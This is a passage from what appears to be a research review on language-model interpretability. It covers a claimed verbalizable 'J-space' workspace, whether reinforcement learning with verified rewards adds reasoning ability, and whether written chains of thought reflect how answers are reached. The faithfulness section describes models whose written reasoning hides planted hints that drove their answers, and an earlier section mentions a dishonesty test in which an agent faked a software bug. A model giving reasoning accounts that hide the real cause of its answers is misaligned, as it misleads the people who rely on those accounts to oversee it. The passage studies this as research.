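The J-space holds so little of the activations' variance that the concept "spider" must also exist outside it. To compare the parts inside and outside the J-space, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracted the average across all the concepts. They then split the result into a J-space component, which typically had 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

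Across 90 two-step questions, swapping only the J-space component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28%. Even this smaller effect might depend on the J-space, because later layers could use the remainder to rebuild the concept there. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder changed only 6% of answers. A large part of the representation therefore has little effect on the inference, which is another reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

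The same was true when the model had to name something it had been told to think of, such as a sport. Swapping J-space components brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 5%.

### One concept for many questions

If many circuits use the same internal concept, swapping it for another should change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors may not match its representations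 of them. The evidence for a general-purpose format is therefore good for countries but much weaker for other subjects.

The network's weights provide further evidence. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small group of attention heads also seems to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the readings remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore mainly affect what is in the J-space and have little direct effect on ordinary output.

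### Writing Spanish without the concept "Spanish"

Some tasks do not depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is in it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space readings about equally often in all these tasks.

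In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can hold the same fact in one form for routine prediction and in another for answering questions.

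The J-space also seems to help the model avoid giving an obvious answer. After a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, the model could name the country or, if told to, name a different one. Removing "France" from the early middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when told to name a different country.

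### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over narrower or wider bands of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less.

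| Little change, even with the heaviest ablation | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising |
| | Translation |
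| | Writing sonnets |

The other two of the fourteen tasks used the same grade-school mathematics problems, but in one the model wrote out its working and in the other it had to answer at once. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that once the model has written down an intermediate result, it no longer has to hold it in the J-space. Each remaining step may then be simple enough to do without the J-space. This fits the view that the text carries results forward. But writing out steps also gives the model extra forward passes, and separating the two explanations would require a version with filler tokens in place of the working.

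Anthropic says in its summary that Claude without the J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong, since the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams. The losses also extended beyond reasoning to trivia and translation. In most of the tasks it still did well, the model can choose from given options or copy from a passage, while the tasks it did worse on require it to come up with the words itself. J-lens vectors are directions for words the model may produce, and leaving the most likely next tokens intact does not protect words it will need later, such as a planned rhyme. The ablation may therefore have damaged the model's ability to compose answers as well as its inference. Giving the two-step questions in multiple-choice form would help separate these effects.

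### What a workspace would need

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) did so in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that describes how neurons could form a workspace. They call the J-space a landmark finding but list several differences from the brain. In the brain, loops of neurons keep the workspace's contents active, and a forward pass has no such loops. The theory also predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions in a stream that also carries everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as an implementation detail, but it matters more for the dispute about reasoning, because a faculty is supposed to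 have parts of its own.

They also asked for evidence of ignition, in which one interpretation suddenly takes over the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word vector that blended two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This looks like ignition, although it happens over successive layers and without a loop.

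In the same collection, the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they find strong evidence for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified system, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter it and what effects they have. They find signs of this but no proof, partly because nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space. The strongest claim is that the model has the workspace of the original theory, which would also require specialised modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence of clearly separate modules. The domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found could be such modules, but they may not work in isolation from one another.

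### Whether the method builds in its result

One objection is that the argument is circular. Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the words a model produces, so it is unsurprising that these vectors affect what the model reports. The researchers accept that some connection of this kind is to be expected from the definition.

The objection is weaker against the experiments on inference. By definition, the vector for "ant" tends to make the word "ant" more likely, but the definition doesn't imply that the model will answer "6". The researchers also ran a check without the J-lens. They averaged activations over sums that had a given intermediate value, such as 21 or 42, and used the differences between these averages to change that value. The changes affected the answer at the same layers where the values had appeared in the J-lens. In the experiment with blended countries,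 a change also appeared near layer 38 without the use of the J-lens.

The charge is stronger against the claims about broadcasting. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues note that a method that selects vectors by their effect on future words is likely to pick ones with large effects inside the network, even if they share no common mechanism. Some might matter mainly for arithmetic and others for fiction. The specialised attention heads are evidence that the vectors do share a mechanism, but the published scores are averages, so those heads may carry only some of the J-space. The method may also exaggerate the contrast with routine processing. It selects vectors by their effect on words, so information about grammar or layout that has no convenient name will tend to fall outside the J-space whether or not the model reasons with it.

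If a model reasons silently with concepts it could express, as the account holds, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. To test this prediction, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested it on tasks without asking for reflections. Its dishonesty score on one test, in which an agent had faked a software bug, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 related words brought the score back to 0.22. Nanda likes the experiment but thinks it adds little support for the account, because several other theories could have suggested the same training.

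### Replication in an open model

Nanda argues that we should expect models to use a shared format for concepts. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which will be needed. Many circuits may later use "basketball", and many other names may lead to it. Representing the concept with a single direction saves each circuit from recognising a different version, much as a standard data format helps parts of a program exchange data. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one reads doesn't need the shared format. Models may need to output the word for almost any concept, so training may gradually align the shared direction with the one that produces the word, which would explain why the format resembles words.

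With two junior researchers, he also tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts, since the original study had found that even ten work nearly as well as 1,000. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, but the results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Reproduced |
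| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clear |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The last two rows matter most for reasoning. On a question like "The capital of the country that makes champagne", a model could combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, rather than infer France and then Paris. The vector for "France" would then work partly because it resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda thinks the difference in depth rules this out for Claude, but he suspects something similar happened with the easier questions he used for Qwen. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic may be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the replication. Until someone replicates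 the results in another company's model, the evidence that the J-space carries inferences comes mostly from Claude.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it misses concepts that take several tokens. For "photosynthesis", it shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They collected short passages that lead up to a chosen word, averaged the activations just before it, and found the direction that best distinguished them from the activations before other words. When they swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. On 126 multi-step questions, the template lens detected long words about as well as short ones, while the J-lens did much worse as words got longer. But the template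 lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

The J-lens readings list separate concepts, such as "Ana, Ben, taller", without showing who is taller, and a longer vocabulary would not fix this. McCoy and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks represent which item has which role, but the model might keep this information outside the J-space, or inside it in a form the J-lens does not show. The main swaps in Claude involve looking up facts and doing sums, where replacing one concept is enough, so they do not show that the J-space could support a deduction about who is taller than whom.

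### Two readings of the J-space

Many kinds of inference share the J-space, and without it two-step questions become nearly impossible while much ordinary prediction survives. This supports the view that reasoning is a separate faculty. However, trivia, summaries and translation also suffer, and these should depend little on a reasoning faculty. A defender could reply that translating a text involves working out what it means. That is reasonable, but a faculty defined that broadly would cover most careful use of language.

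A more basic difficulty is that the J-space seems to hold results without producing them. In the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, so the model apparently added them elsewhere and then wrote 21 into the J-space. Removing the J-space may therefore disrupt the passing of results between computations more than the computations themselves.

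This fits internal coordination better than a separate faculty. Parts that do different jobs could produce an inference together because one can use what another has written. The coordination view needs some adjustment, since the attention heads that copy J-space content seem to be reserved for communication, though not for reasoning. A common format also doesn't show that the parts have to agree. A researcher could test whether they do by putting conflicting concepts into the J-space and checking whether inference fails more often than after an equally large change that creates no conflict.

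To decide between the two readings, researchers need to know which parts of the model turn "spider" into "8", "France" into "Paris", and two comparisons into "Ana". If the same heads and neurons performed all three conversions, and switching them off left translation and the recall of single facts intact, that would be strong evidence for a separate faculty that uses the J-space as its working memory. If each conversion had its own parts, and those parts were also active when the model processes ordinary text, the J-space would be a means of coordination.

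## Whether training for reasoning adds an ability or organises existing ones

Whatever parts turn "spider" into "8" must have formed at some point in training. A reasoning model first learns to predict text and then learns from rewards for correct answers, and it solves far more problems after the second stage. That stage may build something new in the network, such as a reasoning faculty, or it may only change when and how often the model uses what the base model already contains.

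### Learning from checked answers

Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, give a standard form of the update that makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely:

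*change in weights ∝ average of (r − b) × ∇ log P(attempt | problem)*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *b* is the average reward of all attempts at the same problem, and the last term is the change in the model's weights that makes the attempt more likely. Suppose a model tries the height puzzle four times and gives the correct answer, "Ana", once. Then *b* is 0.25, so the last term is multiplied by 0.75 for the correct attempt and by −0.25 for each wrong one.

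If all four attempts are wrong, *r* − *b* is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Training can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model already sometimes produces, which is a reason to expect training to organise existing abilities. But each round of attempts comes from the updated model, so after many rounds it may write solutions that the base model would almost never have produced, much as reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in games such as Go.

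### Success in many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually look incapable of solving it. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Suppose a hypothetical base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% on average and the trained model 80%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 87% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while the trained model stays at 80%. The base model overtakes it at about 80 attempts.

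Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as developers currently use it, makes good solutions more likely without creating new kinds of reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

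With enough attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. The American competition used in several of these studies has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model got 25 school mathematics problems right in fewer than 5% of attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On the competition, five of the six clear cases had at least one. The programming results showed the same crossover, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

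They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier text))*

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely options for each token. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical solutions. However, this test covered only two problems, and because perplexity is an average, it can hide one improbable step in a long solution on which the answer depends.

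Distillation had a different effect. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, so it can learn from steps it would never have tried itself. A distilled model with seven billion parameters still scored well above its base model as *k* increased. This suggests that further training can add abilities, even if short runs of RLVR mostly don't.

### Replies to the narrowing result

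Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let RLVR overtake the base model. *ProRL*, a paper cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), argues that prolonged training expands what models can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of problems.

A total can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of the newly solved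 problems may reflect chance, because a problem with a true success rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Chance less easily explains the rise in pass@256, since it should favour neither model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses and predicts that they will be concentrated among problems the base model rarely solves. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts. Training may therefore commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. If this explanation is correct, the narrowing is a defect of the training method and is weak evidence about whether a better method could add abilities.

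The dispute also assumes that a new ability differs from an improved old one, which is doubtful for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, and pass@256 is 0.4%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 7.7% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the model has gained an ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

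The newest of these studies, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR. First-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so here the range did not narrow. Bangera and Gupta also planted mistakes in written solutions and trained probes to detect them from the activations. The probes did about equally well at every stage, which they take as evidence that RLVR does not change the model's thinking. But first-attempt accuracy rose only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find. The same measurements on a model that improved by 30 points would be a better test.

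### Steering a base model into reasoning

If the base model already has the parts needed for reasoning, it should be possible to use them without changing any weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They collected 430,122 sentences from the reasoning traces of reasoning models and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into categories, and a language model to describe the function of the sentences in each category.

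For each category, they then trained a steering vector for the base model. They gave the base model the text before a typical sentence and adjusted the vector until the base model was likely to continue with the reasoning model's sentence and unlikely to continue with its own. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random samples of the reasoning model's writing to capture features common to all of it, such as use of the first person.

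The reasoning model supplies the trigger. As the base model writes, the reasoning model processes the same text, and the autoencoder uses its activations to identify the category that should come next. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations at several strengths, then keeps the resulting token that the reasoning model considers most probable. Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap that this hybrid closes:

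*gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)*

On 500 competition problems, the results were:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
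| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

The 91% figure comes from the only pair whose reasoning model was trained directly with RLVR. The Llama hybrid closed almost none of the gap, though it closed 56.1% on easier school problems. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions. Another possibility is that distillation had taught the Llama model something its base model lacked, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest.

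Further tests on the RLVR pair cast doubt on how much of the hybrid's 21.0-point gain comes from timing. The bias vector alone raised accuracy by 13.4 points, from 63.4% to 76.8%. Applying the category vectors at random gave 77.8%, so choosing the right category at each moment added the remaining 6.6 points. These results support the claim that reasoning models learn when to use their abilities, but this explains less of the gain than the paper's title implies.

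The reasoning model may also contribute more than timing, because it selects among the candidate tokens as well as the categories. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 steering vectors contain too little information to dictate answers to hundreds of problems. But the token choices also carry information. If the program steered 60 tokens in a 500-token solution and chose between two candidates each time, those choices could carry 60 bits, while an answer that is a whole number below 1,000 needs only about ten. A hybrid whose trigger had no access to the reasoning model's activations or token rankings would be better evidence that the base model already had the ability to solve the problems.

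### Starting with the word "To"

Sinii and colleagues froze a model's weights, added one vector to the residual stream at a single layer, and trained only that vector with RLVR. They had already found that a set of such vectors, one per layer, could match full training. A vector in the last layer is the easiest to interpret because it acts directly on the scores for the next token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one.

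The vector's main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Presumably the word leads into sentences such as "To find the area, we first…", which begin a worked solution. In a Llama model the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

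The vector in the second-to-last layer did more. In the Qwen model, it worked mainly through the final feed-forward block and hardly changed what the attention heads attended to. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. Vectors in earlier layers also helped, but their effects spread through the network and are harder to trace.

One added word cannot teach a model mathematics, so much of the Qwen model's gain must have come from abilities it already had. The result also weakens some of the other evidence. A base model may score badly because it starts its answers in an unhelpful way, and any method that fixes this will seem to have brought out an ability to reason. Venhoff and colleagues' bias vector may have worked partly by changing how the model starts its answers.

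### What changes before and after the steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *Reasoning as State Transition* whether training improves what a model computes before it writes anything. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including the base model, distilled models and a model trained with RLVR. For each version, they trained probes to predict the correct answer from the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt.

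Training improved these predictions much less than it improved the model's written answers. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the largest gain over the base model was 2 points for the probe and 30 points for the written answers. On competition mathematics in the same format, the gains were about 11 and 49 points. The activations at the start were also poor predictors of whether the written answer would be right. This is evidence that the extra training does not build a faculty that solves problems within a single pass, at least in models of this size.

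On the harder tasks, the probes became more accurate as the models wrote, especially in the strongest reasoning models. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary instruction-tuned model the steps that other models had written. Its probe accuracy moved towards that of the model that had written them. Replacing the steps with dots, repetitions of the question or steps for an unrelated problem did not help. Even the base model's activations improved when it read steps written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By this account, a base model can already use good steps, and training mainly teaches it to write them.

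But later steps in good reasoning are more likely to state the answer. If the text already contains "so the statement is false", a probe can succeed by picking up those words, even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved. A fairer test would remove every sentence that states or directly implies the answer. The model would then have to draw the last inference itself, and a researcher could check whether the base model does this as well as the reasoning model does.

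### Features that appear after training

The main evidence that training adds something comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on an eight-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words typical of the model's reasoning, which express uncertainty, reflection or a change of approach, and ranked the features by how strongly they responded around those words. After examining the top 200 by hand, they kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

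Strengthening some of these features improved results. Strengthening one raised the score on the American competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30. The researchers had picked the most promising features by their effect on another mathematics test, where the best gain was 2.2 points.

To find out when the features formed, Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and ordinary text, then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if one of the autoencoder's features pointed in nearly the same direction.

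| What the autoencoder was trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The features therefore seem to depend on the extra training and not just on the text. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss a feature whose direction only rotated during training, in which case the base model might represent uncertainty in a different direction.

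It is also unclear whether such features have much to do with reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an autoencoder tends to pick out whatever regularly accompanies reasoning. The penalty that keeps most features inactive favours simpler, more stable signals. The word "wait" is one such signal, because it looks much the same in every solution while the reasoning around it varies.

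Ma and colleagues tested this in several models, including the one that Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same autoencoder. They chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though some did so only weakly. For 248 of the features that did not respond, another language model wrote ordinary passages designed to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning designed not to. None of the 248 reliably distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in this test.

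This does not directly refute the claim about the 46 features, because Ma and colleagues selected their features differently. They also use a strict standard and note that reasoning could be spread over many features. But Galichin and colleagues started from a list of words, so their method is especially vulnerable to this objection. The feature for surprise that Kim and colleagues used to steer conversations has a similar weakness.

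The two kinds of result are compatible. Venhoff and colleagues found directions that, when added, make a base model check its work, while Galichin and colleagues looked for directions that the base model uses by itself. A base model could have layers that respond to a "check this" signal but nothing that produces the signal at the right time. In that case, training would add the parts that produce the signal and reuse the parts that respond to it.

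### Why existing parts could still be a faculty

Several of these studies support the view that reasoning models reuse what their base models learned, but they do not rule out a separate faculty. A small change that unlocks performance shows that the necessary parts existed beforehand, but not that they are all general-purpose. A faculty could form while the model learns to predict text, which contains many proofs, calculations and arguments, and RLVR could then teach the model to use it more often. A single vector that switched on such a faculty would look just like one that coordinated general-purpose parts.

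When the ability formed and how the network organises it are separate questions, and each combination of answers predicts something different:

| | Formed before RLVR | Formed during RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faculty | Removing the same parts harms reasoning selectively in both models | Removing the parts harms reasoning selectively only in the reasoning model |
| Internal coordination | No removal is selective in either model, and the parts already interact in the base model | No removal is selective in either model, and the interactions appear or strengthen with training |

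A researcher could remove the same parts from the base model and the model trained for reasoning, then compare how much each gets worse at mathematics, logic, translation and factual recall. If the base model solves few problems to begin with, its accuracy can't fall much, so she would first have to raise its score, perhaps by starting its answers with a word such as "To".

The closest experiment so far is in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method resembles RLVR, but it uses the reward to score activations without changing the weights. A feature gets a high score if it contributes to correct final answers over whole solutions, so the method doesn't depend on words like "wait". Removing the top features cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instruction-following,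 removing the top features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than random removal caused. The faculty view predicts this selective damage, but the instruction-following score was too low to fall much further, and a single comparison task cannot show that other abilities survive.

Li and colleagues also identified important neurons in an instruction-tuned mathematics model and strengthened the same neurons in a distilled reasoning model, without repeating the search. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.8% on competition-level problems and from 75.2% to 78.0% on school mathematics. Both models descend from the same base model, so the neurons may have acquired their role before the two diverged. That would fit a faculty formed in pretraining, but it would also fit general-purpose neurons that mathematics uses heavily. Strengthening random neurons in the distilled model would show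 how much of the improvement depends on these particular ones.

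## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Training that rewards correct answers does not directly reward accurate written steps. A model can write that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, so Ana is tallest, even if it chose "Ana" because her name came first. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. It covers three questions: whether the steps cause the answer, whether they mention what caused it, and whether they describe the computation that produced it.

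These questions can have different answers. The program that Levy and colleagues imagine adds ten to every number it writes. It depends on those written numbers, but they do not describe its calculation. A model could also solve the height puzzle in its activations and then write an accurate account of how it did so, in which case its answer would not depend on the account. If a misleading hint made a model write a false step, that step could lead to a wrong answer even though the written steps did not mention the hint.

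### Planted hints

Researchers can plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it. Chen and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models in 2025.

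Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions, and its written steps mention the hint on 10 of those. The faithfulness score is 10 / 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

Because models choose tokens at random, some answers would have switched without the hint. If repeating the original questions moves 4 answers in 100 to the same wrong option, the hint caused only about 36 of the 40 switches, and the score rises to 10 / 36, or 28%. A mention of the hint is also weak evidence that the chain describes the hint's influence, since a model could mention it only as matching the result of a calculation.

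Training can change how often models mention such influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. So a model that leaves out a hint is not always unable to report it. But a model trained this way might mention every hint it meets, including those that had no effect, and researchers would have to check for that separately.

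### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written steps cause the answer. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer is the same wherever the chain stops, the missing sentences probably did not decide it.

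In another experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

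The scores in the last two columns below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
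| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |

A chain of thought changed fewer than 10% of answers on three of the eight tests, but more than 60% on algebra. On the logic test, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the chains without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. Replacing the steps with dots did not help the tested model, although filler tokens do help some later models.

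An unchanged answer is ambiguous in the same way as a failed ablation. When the text is missing, the model may work out the answer from the question alone, even if it would normally have relied on the text. Lanham and colleagues also warn that an explanation written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers that stayed the same with and without a chain occurred mostly when the model already strongly favoured one option, while unfaithful chains were more likely when its initial preference was weak. The share of answers that a chain changes is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness.

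Tests that cut reasoning chains short show that later steps still matter for newer models on difficult questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on graduate-level science and a harder version of the exam questions, and found that accuracy rose as the models received more of the chain. When stronger models were given the beginnings of incorrect chains, they sometimes recovered and sometimes stayed with the mistake.

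### Rerunning from a single sentence

Forcing an early answer can underestimate a sentence whose effect comes much later. For example, a plan to check a result by another method does not contain the answer, but it may lead the model to it fifty sentences later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model continue to the end. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set the model wrote something else in its place. They kept only the replacements that differed enough in meaning, and then compared the final answers:

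*importance = Σ p(a without the sentence) × log [p(a without the sentence) / p(a with the sentence)]*

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The score is zero if the sentence doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If the model gives each of two answers half the time without the sentence, but gives the first 90% of the time with it, the score is 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

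This is good evidence of causation. Both sets of runs share the same text up to the sentence, so the model has the same activations at that point, and random sampling determines what it writes next. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the sentence and what follows from it.

Most of the experiments used a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences each. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer early, sentences containing calculations had the largest effect. When they had it regenerate the rest of the solution, sentences that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier step mattered more. Their explanation is that a plan often determines the calculations after it, so the model will write much the same calculation again if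 a researcher removes it.

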